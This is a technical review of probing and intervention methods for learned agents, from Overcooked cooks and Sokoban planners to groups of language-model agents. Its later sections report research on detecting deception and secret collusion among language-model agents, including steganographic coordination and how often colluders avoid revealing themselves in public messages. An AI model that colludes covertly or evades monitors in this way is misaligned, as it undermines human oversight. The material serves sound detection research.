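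The researchers compared this cook with one trained with a single partner and another trained with varied partners whose tasks it couldn't choose. Probe accuracy was highest for the cook that had varied partners and could choose their tasks, and lowest for the one that couldn't choose tasks. The researchers conclude that partner modelling emerges when a cook can influence what its partner does. They also found support for this in training. When they made the cook faster, it had less reason to account for its partner and learned a policy that ignored the partner's abilities.

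However, the cook trained with only one partner scored higher than the cook trained with many partners it could not direct. This is puzzling because the first cook never had a reason to tell partners apart, so at least some of the information about speed must enter memory in another way. A slow partner leaves the pot empty for longer, and a memory that only tracks the kitchen will reflect that. The probes received the memory averaged over the episode so far, which makes such traces easier to detect. The study included no control probes on raw observations averaged in the same way or on an untrained network.

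The cook without control also had less evidence about its partner's speed. The partner worked on one task for the first half of the episode and then switched to the other, so before the switch the cook had no direct evidence of the partner's speed at the second task. Some of the cook's lower score may come from this rather than from tracking its partner less closely. Running all three networks on the same recorded episodes could test this.

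Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" cooks that observed only their own tile, direction and held object. When paired with new partners of varying competence, these cooks averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a cook trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. The researchers describe this as partner modelling too, but the evidence here is the cooks' performance, not a probe. A cook could do well by fetching onions itself when it detects that no soup is ready, without estimating its partner's competence.

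*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) looks for a partner model in the same game without using a probe. Its agent predicts the next state of the kitchen, and the researchers infer which action it expects from its partner by comparing the partner's predicted position with the partner's current one. This avoids the risk that a probe works out the action itself instead of reading it from the agent's activations, but the method covers only the next step and only agents that make such predictions.

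### Hidden cards

In card games, the interesting concepts are often beliefs about things no one can see. *SkyNet* studies Skyjo, in which each player starts with a grid of 12 cards, mostly face down, and tries to end with a low total. The paper compares an ordinary agent with one that has extra outputs for predicting who will win and how the players will rank. After 1,000 rounds of training, the agent with these outputs won 75.3% of its games against the ordinary one.

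Linear probes on 44,179 decisions from 150 games could decode visible facts from both agents, such as the number of face-down cards ($R^2$ between 0.75 and 0.85). For the total value of the hidden cards, $R^2$ was below zero for the ordinary agent and had the small positive values mentioned earlier for the other agent. The paper's interpretation is that the extra outputs make the network more likely to keep information about hidden cards that the ordinary agent discards.

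There is reason to doubt this. The average card in the deck is worth about 5, so ten face-down cards should add up to about 50 and two to about 10. The number of face-down cards should therefore predict their total fairly well, and that number was easy to decode from both agents. A probe that scores below zero must have failed to pick up even this relationship. With 512 activations and only 150 games, it may have overfitted to particular games. The positive scores don't show that the agents have beliefs about which cards are hidden, since a rough count would be enough to produce them.

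A better concept would be how far the hidden total is above or below what the count suggests. But nobody in Skyjo has seen the face-down cards, so even a perfect player could predict very little about this difference, using only what the visible cards rule out. Hanabi, a cooperative game, looks more promising because players see everyone's cards except their own and can learn about their own hand from a partner's hints and moves.

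### Whether the task requires tracking others

Hanabi is among the games that Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They covered 37 scenarios, including the landmark task, Overcooked kitchens and battles modelled on the video game StarCraft. Their "probes" are not concept regressions. They measure statistical dependence between what agents have observed and what they do, without naming any particular concept. One such measure is

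$$I(H_t^i;\, A_t^i \mid O_t^i),$$

the information that agent $i$'s memory $H_t^i$ gives about its next action $A_t^i$ beyond what its current observation $O_t^i$ gives. Another measures how much one agent's past helps to predict another agent's next action, once the second agent's own past is known.

The researchers also trained matching policies with and without memory and compared their rewards. In all 37 scenarios, the learned policies' actions depended on history to some extent, but high rewards required memory in only 43% of them. A probe that finds a teammate's earlier position in a policy's memory may therefore have found information that does little for the policy's reward, and a probe may find nothing because the task can be solved without tracking anyone. Tessera and colleagues cite earlier work showing that on many maps of a popular StarCraft benchmark, agents can succeed while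 ignoring their observations.

In the landmark task, policies with memory earned significantly more than policies without memory, by 2.5 points on average, even though every position is visible. One possible reason is that an agent with memory can work out the others' speed and direction. Matiisen and colleagues' agents had no memory, so probing recurrent agents in the same task could show whether their activations contain more about the others' destinations than a single snapshot allows.

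Another measure captures whether two agents' simultaneous actions are related in a way that their current observations don't explain. Tessera and colleagues found that coordination often took this form. It can arise when agents settle on separate roles, such as heading for different landmarks, but the measure can't distinguish a fixed role from a response to what the partner is doing. To separate the two, they use the measure based on the partner's past. That measure was highest in a task where a speaker that can't move must use a narrow message channel to tell a listener which landmark to go to. The listener can't learn the goal any other way, so its memory would be a good place to look for information that came from another agent.

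## Tests of whether the policy uses a decodable concept

Suppose the last layer of a cook's policy network has two units. The partner's horizontal position relative to the cook is $x$, which is positive when the partner is on the right. Both units copy $x$, so $u_1 = u_2 = x$. The cook steps left if $u_1 > 0$ and right otherwise, which keeps it out of the partner's way.

A probe on $u_2$ alone predicts the partner's position perfectly. But if a researcher sets $u_2$ to zero at every time step, the cook makes the same moves as before. If the researcher sets $u_1$ to zero instead, the cook steps right every time, even when its partner is there. The position is decodable from either unit, but the policy chooses actions using only the copy in $u_1$. A probe's score can't show this, because it doesn't depend on how the rest of the network uses the activations.

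### Behavioural tests and the game of Hex

Researchers can test whether a policy uses a concept without changing the network. They build situations in which the concept determines the right move and count how often the agent makes that move. For the cook, they could use two kitchens that differ only in whether the partner is on the left or the right.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined such tests with linear probes on agents that learned the board game Hex by AlphaZero's method. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to build a chain between their own two edges of the board wins. The main agent, whose network has eight layers, won 92% of its games as first player on a 9×9 board against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at this size.

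The nine concepts are patterns from guides for Hex players. In a "bridge", for example, two empty cells link two of a player's pieces. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and connects the pieces. Seven of the patterns suggest where to move. The other two, "dead" and "captured" cells, mark places where a move is wasted.

Each pattern came in two versions. In the short-term version, the pattern is already connected to the player's edges, so using it wins the game. In the long-term version, it isn't yet connected, so using it helps but doesn't win immediately. The researchers generated 2,500 boards per concept, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered at random, and fitted a probe to every layer. As a control task to measure selectivity, they rearranged every board's cells in the same way, which keeps the information but destroys its meaning in Hex.

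The behavioural tests use 100 boards per concept. On these boards, the opponent also has a nearly complete chain, so the agent loses unless it uses the pattern. This threat is necessary because the agent's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position where it was certain to win, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. For dead and captured cells, the agent passed if it never filled such a cell in the rest of a game against itself.

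Selectivity was high for the short-term versions of the concepts and slightly lower for the long-term ones. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win. It still wasted moves in 25% of the tests for dead and captured cells, and probes for those two concepts also did worse. Long-term concepts were easiest to decode from the middle layers and short-term ones from the last layers, perhaps because short-term concepts are directly relevant to the next move.

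The agent chooses its moves with a search guided by the network, so Lovering and colleagues tested the search and the network's own move probabilities separately. Test performance improved about halfway through training, and the search began to pass before the network did. Test performance also started to improve before probe accuracy did, although both levelled off near the end. The researchers conclude that the search finds the patterns first, and that the network then learns them as it learns to predict the search's choices.

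An early pass may therefore show only that the search tried the winning move and found that it worked. The exact timing is less certain because the researchers dated each improvement by a 5% rise over the starting value, and a probe that starts with high accuracy has less room to rise. They also checked whether the network learned which cells are neighbours before it learned the other concepts, and found that it learned them all at about the same time.

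An agent can pass a behavioural test of a concept without using that concept. In all the tests of helpful patterns, the opponent is about to win, so a general habit of blocking the opponent's chain might be enough to pass. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point out that pass rates differed somewhat between concepts. They did not check whether the agent misuses a pattern on the same boards where its network fails to recognize it. Their study shows that the concepts are decodable and that the agent plays as if it had them, but not that the decoded information produces the moves.

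### Erasing a concept

Establishing that link requires an intervention, which means overwriting activations while the agent runs. To erase a concept, the researcher first fits a linear probe and scales its weights to length 1, which gives a direction $d$. Whenever the network computes the layer's activations $h$, the researcher removes their component along $d$,

$$h' = h - (h^\top d)\,d,$$

and lets the remaining layers compute an action from $h'$. Since $h'^\top d = 0$, the probe now gives the same answer for every input. If the policy used this component, its actions should change.

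In the two-unit policy, the result depends on the probe. Ridge regression puts equal weight on both units, so $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Erasing this direction turns $(x, x)$ into $(0, 0)$, and the cook no longer responds to its partner. The lasso may keep only the second unit, so $d = (0,1)$. Erasing that direction gives $(x, 0)$, and the cook behaves as before. A new probe could still decode the position from $u_1$, so the second result doesn't show that the policy ignores it. A researcher who finds no change in behavior should therefore fit a new probe to the edited activations to check that the concept is gone.

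Even a researcher who finds every copy of a concept can miss that the policy uses it, because backup pathways can preserve the policy's behavior. Suppose the cook steps left if $u_1 + u_2 > 0$, where the two units are equal copies of the concept. Setting either unit to zero halves the sum but leaves its sign unchanged, so the cook makes the same move. The researcher has to zero both at once to see that the cook uses them. In a larger network, a later layer may also recompute the concept from information that bypasses the edited layer.

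Erasure can also remove information about other concepts. If "my partner holds a dish" and "the soup is ready" usually occur together, the probe's direction may carry information about both. A cook that stops going to the pot after the edit may have stopped because it lost information about the soup rather than the dish. Researchers can test for this by checking whether probes for other concepts still work after the edit, and whether the cook can still do things that shouldn't depend on the dish.

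Finally, the edited activations may be unlike any the network produced in training, and the agent may malfunction as a result. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) tests for this in a language model by inserting random activations in place of the real ones. The equivalent test for erasure is to remove a random direction. The comparison is fairest when that direction accounts for about as much of the activations' variation as the concept direction does, since a direction along which they barely vary can be removed with little effect.

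### Shifting and swapping activations

A researcher can also change the concept's value instead of removing it. Steering does this by adding a multiple of the concept's direction $d$ to the activation $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $d$ points towards "my partner is on the right", adding it should make the cook start stepping left, provided the policy uses the concept. Steering is usually better evidence than erasure because the predicted change is specific, and a malfunction would seldom produce it.

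Activation swapping, usually called activation patching, takes the new value from another run. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, describes the procedure. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest, the "clean" and the "corrupted" input, and stores the activations. The network then runs on the corrupted input again, with the activation at one chosen place replaced by the clean one. The effect at layer $\ell$ is

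$$\mathcal{M}(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}) - \mathcal{M}(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a measure of the output, such as the probability of stepping left. In the original two-unit policy, copying $u_1$ from a run with the partner on the right into a run with the partner on the left reverses the cook's step. Copying $u_2$ has no effect.

Values swapped in from another scene are ones the network really produces, but they may not fit with the rest of its activations. Copying a whole layer also transfers every difference between the two scenes, not just the concept being tested. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that results depend on the choice of inputs, the amount swapped and the measure of behaviour, and that they show a causal contribution to the behaviour, not everything the network does to produce it.

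Swapping only the component along one direction carries a further risk. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) notes that this can change behaviour without revealing the pathway the network normally uses. Consider a different policy, in which $u_1 = x$ has no effect on the action and $u_2$ controls the action but is always 0. This policy ignores the partner. Now take the activations $(-1, 0)$, with the partner on the left, and replace their component along $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ with the one from $(1, 0)$, with the partner on the right:

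$$h' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,d = (0, 1).$$

The swap raises $u_2$ to 1, and the action changes. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the policy uses the partner's position. Swapping each unit separately would reveal the error, because neither swap alone has any effect.

The direction may also reflect what happens after the agent chooses. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a single agent without memory to reach a goal by either of two routes. They recorded successful runs along each route and steered with the difference between the average activations. The agent took the upper route 43% of the time without steering and 41% of the time when steered towards it. At the fork, the agent's observation is the same whichever route it then takes, so its activations are the same too. The difference in the averages comes entirely from squares the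 agent reached after choosing. For the same reason, a probe for "the agent is taking the upper route" could score well on most time steps even if what it detects doesn't affect the choice.

### Editing plans in Sokoban

The most detailed interventions on probe directions in a game-playing agent come from studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. These studies involve only one agent. Their main network has a recurrent memory with separate activations for each square of the board, so researchers can edit what it represents about a particular square.

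*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used linear probes to decode two concepts at every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either concept can also take the value "never". The researchers then built levels with a short and a long route to the same solution. To send the agent the long way, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

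| Share of levels in which the edit succeeded | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights, scaled to a similar size, sent the agent the long way in about 30% of levels for most layers, though the rate varied enormously between sets of random weights. A control matters because disturbing the squares on the short route is apparently sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The probe weights did far better in most of the comparisons, and in the examples shown, the plan decoded from the network changed to match the new route.

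Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on difficult levels that nobody had designed for the purpose. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's output to a chosen value $\alpha$. For a probe with weights $p$, this is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h^\top p).$$

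If the output is already high enough, the activations stay as they are. The table compares how well each probe predicted its concept with how often an edit changed the agent's action accordingly. The last column gives the success rate when the researchers could try several alternatives and count a success if any of them worked.

| Concept | Probe's F1 score | Average effect of edits | Best-case effect |
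|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next box was slightly easier to decode than the agent's direction, yet editing it changed the action in only 5.5% of cases, a clear gap between decoding and control. The small effects for three of the concepts don't prove that the network doesn't use them. The first study redirected the agent in over 90% of its levels by editing the same kind of concept, the agent's own movement.

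The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. The first edited a whole route, in levels with a good alternative. The second edited only the current square of the box, target or agent, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the activations for other squares still contained contradictory information. The strength of the edit, $\alpha$, also matters, because low values may do nothing and high ones can make the agent move at random. Even during editing, the network often did not push a box into a position from which the box could never reach a target, and it usually returned to a better plan when the editing stopped.

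A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), inspected the network's hidden state directly instead of using probes. The researchers examined all 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, and labelled 59 of them as storing the planned paths of the agent or the boxes. To test the labels, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the previous observation alone. This removes the information the channel carried over from earlier steps but keeps its activations closer to normal than zeroing them would.

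Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly selected path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

The researchers also steered the agent by editing the channels directly. Edits to the channels for the agent's movement succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with at most 20.7% for the probe. The researchers explain that these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their test included steps when it was. The probe results evidently understated how much the network uses this concept. Steering along a probe's weights may have a weak effect because the weights are a poor way to control the concept, or because the researcher tested it at moments when the concept doesn't matter.

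### Interventions in groups of agents

Examples with several agents are much rarer. In their 2025 paper on multi-agent interpretability, Poupart and colleagues still listed steering a swarm's coordination and intervening on learned communication as future work. Researchers have since steered groups of agents, but mainly to control them rather than to test whether they use a concept.

In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied eight simulated quadrotors that share a policy for flying to their goals without collisions. Each quadrotor observes its own state, its two nearest neighbours and nearby obstacles. The researchers decomposed the policy's activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once, and selected those that correlated most strongly with a target behaviour, such as flying in a square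 formation. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network to edit these features at each time step, while keeping the original policy fixed.

The method could make the quadrotors hold a formation and also avoid surveillance cameras. But the original policy had never encountered cameras, and Das and colleagues say its activations don't directly represent avoiding them. The researchers instead used features related to sideways movement, speed and clearance. So successful steering doesn't show that the policy had the concept, especially when a second network supplies the missing information and learns which edits increase reward.

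Poupart and colleagues steered a simulated football team that presses its opponents hard and seldom passes. They added a direction to the team's activations, computed from gradients to make actions that led to completed passes more likely. Completed passes rose from 6.0 to 29.8 per match. A random direction that changed the players' action probabilities by nearly the same amount on average gave 5.6. The gradient-based direction also increased passing against other opponents. But it represents whatever promotes passing, and the researchers warn that such an effect doesn't establish what the direction means. To test a concept, one could fit a probe for "a teammate is unmarked", shift the activations along the probe's weights, and see whether the player with the ball passes to that teammate more often.

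Some evidence that Overcooked agents use a decodable concept comes from behaviour alone. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* paired a cook with partners from early, middle and late stages of training, and decoded the partner's stage from the cook's activations. The researchers then compared the cook's action probabilities in the same kitchen state with different partners. In one example, the cook tended to move away from an early-stage partner, but preferred to put its onion in the pot when the partner was well trained, apparently expecting help. The effect of the partner's stage was statistically significant for every agent tested in every kitchen. Something besides the current state must therefore affect the cook's choice, but it could be a trace of recent events rather than the decoded training stage.

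Swapping memories between episodes could settle this. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting an episode with the cook's memory from an earlier one, to see whether it helps with the same partner, but they did not intervene on the memory themselves. One could learn more by giving the cook a memory from an episode with a partner that was fast at serving soup, pairing it with a partner that is slow at serving, and seeing which task the cook assigns first. Also transplanting a memory from an episode with a slow server would control for the disruption caused by replacing the memory.

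### When the partner reacts

A change in team reward after an edit is a poor measure of whether the agent used the concept, because it combines the edit's direct effect with the partner's reaction to the agent's new behaviour and the agent's reaction in turn. Sokoban avoids this problem because everything that happens after an edit follows from the edited agent and the puzzle.

The immediate effect of the edit is easy to isolate because the partner's past behaviour is the same with and without it, and the partner has had no chance to respond. The researcher computes the agent's action probabilities on a recorded history with and without the edit and compares them. To measure the later effect, the researcher has to let the agents play on from the changed action.

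Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied pairs of language-model agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses between two actions every round. They found a direction in the activations that separates messages about mutual benefit from selfish ones. On fixed histories, adding this direction in the later layers shifted the preference between the two actions more than adding a random direction did. When they ran whole games with the direction erased at every choice of action, the rate at which agents switched actions between rounds rose from 6% to 70% in one model.

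The agents remained confident in each choice, so the edit hadn't simply made them act at random. But each changed action also influenced both agents' next choices through the shared history, so the 64-point rise is an effect on the whole interaction. Lorè and colleagues also note that they didn't try erasing random directions, so the result may not be specific to the direction they erased.

For a kitchen, one can separate the partner's reaction by running the edited cook twice, once with a partner that replays its recorded moves and once with a partner that responds normally. If $G$ is the team's total reward, then

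$$G_{\text{edit, live}} - G_{\text{no edit}} = \big(G_{\text{edit, replay}} - G_{\text{no edit}}\big) + \big(G_{\text{edit, live}} - G_{\text{edit, replay}}\big).$$

Suppose the cooks score 200 without the edit, 120 with the edit and a replayed partner, and 180 with the edit and a live partner. The edit lowers the score by 80 when the partner can't adapt, and the partner's adaptation recovers 60. The overall loss of only 20 would make the concept look nearly irrelevant, because the live partner has taken over much of the edited cook's work.

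Teammates' reactions can also exaggerate the effect of an edit. Matiisen and colleagues found that agents trained together cope badly with partners that behave in unfamiliar ways. If an edit makes one such agent head for a different landmark, its teammates may fail to cover the one it left, which would lower the team's reward further. Grupen reports that reward collapses when built-in concepts are edited in teams that coordinate, and this collapse may be exaggerated in the same way.

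When the partner's moves are replayed, they soon stop making sense. The partner may reach for an onion that the edited cook never put down, so it is best to use short replays that start from many different moments. *MAGIC* (2026), a training method for cooperative agents, uses a related comparison. It starts two branches from the same state, changes only one agent's action between them, and uses a learned model to predict how the teammates' futures diverge. A researcher with a simulator could run the real partners instead, starting one branch with the cook's normal action and the other with the action it takes after the edit. If the edit lasts for only that step, any later difference between the branches comes from the changed action and any change the edit left in the cook's memory. Resetting the memory to its unedited value after that step would leave only the effect of the action.

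## What probes read in groups of language-model agents

A language-model agent reads and writes text, unlike a cook in the kitchen game. Its input, called the context, contains a system prompt with the agent's instructions, followed by everything the agent has read and written so far. The model splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes activations for every token at every layer, so researchers must choose which tokens to probe. They often choose the last token of a message, because its activations can include information from all the text before it.

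The concepts are often social, such as belief, deception or collusion, and no simulator stores their true values. Labels usually come from the role the researcher assigned to each agent, or from another language model that judges the transcript. If a researcher tells one agent to deceive and another to be honest, a probe that separates the two may be detecting the instruction to deceive in the first agent's context, whether or not that agent plans to comply.

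### Beliefs of characters in a story

Studies of belief often use stories in which a character misses an event and so believes something the reader knows to be false. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who fitted linear probes to the activations of two small language models as they processed such stories. Steering the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' answers, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. This is fairly good evidence that the models use the representations of belief that the probes detect. The overview also reports that representations of another person's beliefs are less stable under irrelevant changes of wording than representations of the all-knowing reader's view.

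*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the method to a model that processes video, using scenes in a simple grid world. Probes could decode the protagonist's belief from many of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In both experiments, a single model represents the beliefs of characters it observes, and no agents interact.

Research on deception in games is closer to the multi-agent case. *Lies We Can See* (2026) mentions that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used linear probes to detect deception by language-model agents playing Among Us, a game in which some players have a hidden hostile role. Their probes also read one agent at a time.

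### Scoring a committee

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) combined activations from several agents to detect secret collusion in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three tiers. In the first, Core, four agents discuss a decision for three rounds and then vote between two options. In the collusion runs, two agents have system prompts with instructions to push for the worse option, and they can talk privately beforehand. In the control runs, all four agents are honest. There are 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medical ethics and auditing.

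The colluders sometimes ignored their instructions, so Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted for the target and their messages showed coordination. They recorded activations at the last token of each agent's public messages, in five middle layers, and averaged them over the three rounds. They then trained a logistic regression to separate colluders from honest agents in the same runs. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction $d$. Agent $j$'s score is $s_j = z_j^\top d$, where $z_j$ is the agent's standardized activations.

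Deciding whether a group contains colluders requires combining the four agents' scores. The best method depends on how many agents collude and how much each one's score shifts, so Rose and colleagues tried five. In the table, $s_{[1]}$ is the highest score in the group and $s_{[4]}$ is the lowest.

| Method | Score for the group |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | $s_{[1]}$ |
| Deception Split | $\tfrac12(s_{[1]}+s_{[2]})-\tfrac12(s_{[3]}+s_{[4]})$ |
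| Asymmetry Probe | Logistic regression on the variance, range and mean of the scores, and on the Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | Logistic regression on all four agents' activations, placed in order of their scores and compressed to 50 numbers |
| Activation Alignment | Average cosine similarity between the activations of each pair of agents |

Deception Split requires knowing the number of colluders. Activation Alignment measures whether the agents' activations point in similar directions, and doesn't use the direction $d$.

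### From committees to other tasks

The other two tiers, Transfer and Stego, test whether detectors trained on Core work in other settings. Transfer has six kinds of task, including code review, stock analysis and news writing, with 36 collusion runs and 36 control runs. Stego has 20 blackjack sessions, each played with and without a colluding pair that shares information through ordinary-sounding conversation. For both tiers, the researchers used only activations from the final round.

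They tested four openly available models, each with a probe trained on its own Core activations. For each model, at least four of the five methods had an area under the curve of 1.00 on Core. The table gives the results for Transfer and then Stego.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.98 | 0.56, 0.74 |
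| Deception Split | 0.88, 0.99 | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.69, 0.87 | 0.65, 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87, 1.00 | 0.93, 1.00 | 0.86, 0.99 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82, 1.00 | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.75, 1.00 | 0.62, 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48, 1.00 | 0.73, 1.00 | 0.58, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.99 |

The best method for each model scores at least 0.99 on Stego, but identifying that method requires seeing the results first. Someone who had chosen Deception Split in advance for GPT-OSS-20B would have scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. That model also produced no usable collusion runs in three of the six Transfer tasks.

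A method with a high area under the curve can still miss most collusion when few false alarms are allowed. With Llama on Transfer, the best method caught 38% of collusion runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This figure is imprecise because the tier has only 36 honest runs, so a 1% rate means no false alarms. Detection was also harder in larger groups. With eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, Deception Split's score fell from 0.88 to 0.575 on Transfer, although detection on Stego remained almost perfect.

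Rose and colleagues also tried the detectors on agents that nobody had told to collude. In this task, taken from another research group, two agents must check each other's work, but a bug prevents them from sending enough of it to check, and they sometimes approve it anyway. The three methods based only on the scores $s_j$ did no better than chance, while Activation Alignment reached 0.638 and Sorted Concatenation reached 0.728. It isn't clear that this counts as collusion, since the agents may simply have shown poor judgement.

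### Reading the text instead

An alternative to probing is to have a language model read the agents' public messages. On Stego, Qwen3-32B flagged only 1 of the 20 collusion runs. Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, flagged every run, including the honest ones, when it had no details of the threat. When given a description of the threat and examples of similar blackjack sessions, it classified all 40 runs correctly. The public messages apparently contained enough evidence for a strong model to detect collusion when given this context.

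The probes were not trained on blackjack, so the fairer comparison gives Claude, the text reader, examples from Core. Claude then caught 11 of the 20 collusion runs with no false alarms, well short of the best probes' results. The comparison still favors the probes, because they read activations computed from the colluders' system prompts, which contain instructions to collude, while Claude sees only public messages.

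### Agents who were told to collude and refused

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested whether such probes detect the instruction or the decision to follow it. They reused the 50 Core scenarios with groups of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents. They also added agents who received the same collusion instruction, plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to follow it, and who then refused in the private channel.

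A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish colluders from these refusers (area under the curve 0.46, about the same as guessing). The original study had checked, as a control, whether a probe could separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it could not, as expected. That control couldn't have revealed this problem, because neither half had received a collusion instruction.

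Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers and several kinds of honest agents as negative examples. They trained a second probe only on agents that had all received the same prompt, which let them choose whether to join the scheme. Some joined and others refused, so this probe could not use differences in the prompt to tell them apart. The table shows the area under the curve for individual agents.

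| Comparison | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents who joined and agents who refused, same prompt | 0.86 | 0.98 |

For the middle row, the researchers reran the model on the same public messages without the secret parts of the context. The first probe's score fell from 1.00 to 0.61, so it had relied mostly on the instruction or on the note about refusing. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input, and the drop was smaller with two other models, whose scores stayed near 0.8. The free-choice probe seems to detect something about the decision, but it would be a weak monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 45% of collusion attempts, compared with 86% for the other probe. Its worst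 false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private.

Simple baselines that use no activations were surprisingly strong. Message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size together separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an area of 0.883. A rule that flags any vote for the target reached 0.990 after the vote, though it detects nothing before then. This also matters for NARCBench's code-review task, where the final responses probed include the vote.

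Mohsin and Rahman also found that in 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, which limits what any text reader could detect. A classifier given the option that each public message supported detected only 5% of all attempts. Much of the probes' advantage over text readers therefore comes from access to private information.

Two further experiments suggest that the probes detect more than the wording of an instruction. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies, so that it pushed for the target without any instruction in its prompt. The probe trained on instructed colluders separated these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies with an area of 0.995. The free-choice probe reached 0.928, and a text classifier reached 0.807. The probes might still be detecting some other trace of the colluders' replies, such as their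 tone.

In the other experiment, the researchers erased the first probe's direction while colluders wrote their messages. The success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%, whereas it was 43% when they erased a random direction. Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman think the direction mainly represents an active goal that the agent hasn't rejected, however it acquired that goal. This explains the results well, though they did not test it directly.

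### One agent's state or a property of the group

A detector can sometimes identify collusion without measuring any relation between the agents, but this is not always possible. Suppose that each of two agents has an internal value of $+1$ or $-1$ for the option it intends to support, and that both values are equally common. If the agents collude, their values always match, and otherwise they match half the time. Neither agent's activations alone can distinguish the two cases, so the researcher has to compare both agents' activations.

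NARCBench's colluders are much easier to find. Peak Suspicion reaches 1.00 on Core even though it scores each agent separately and keeps only the highest score. Deception Split and the Asymmetry Probe compare the agents' scores, which probably helps when an unfamiliar task raises everyone's score. But two agents that had each been told to deceive, without knowing about the other, could produce the same pattern of scores as colluders.

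Sorted Concatenation uses every agent's activations, but compression and logistic regression are both linear here. Once the agents are in order, the group's score before the final conversion to a probability is

$$b + \sum_{j=1}^{4} w_j^\top z_{[j]},$$

one term per agent, where $z_{[j]}$ are the activations of the agent with the $j$th highest score. No term measures whether two agents' activations match. Activation Alignment does measure a relation directly, but two agents with similar secret instructions may have similar activations even if they never coordinate. Its results also vary a lot between tasks. For Qwen3-32B, they range from 0.28 to 0.71 across the Transfer tasks, so collusion does not shift the similarity in a consistent direction.

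Mohsin and Rahman's results point the same way. They tried a statistic that considers every possible set $C$ of suspects in a group $A$ and compares its average score with that of everyone else:

$$S(C) = \frac{\bar{s}_C - \bar{s}_{A\setminus C}}{\sqrt{1/|C| + 1/|A\setminus C|}}.$$

The set with the largest value is the suspected coalition. This method identified the colluders exactly without being told how many there were, but mostly because the probe scores showed which agents had received the instruction. When used to detect whether collusion was happening, it caught 76% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while taking the highest individual score caught 86%. In an early version of the benchmark, a probe even caught every "colluder" who had no partner.

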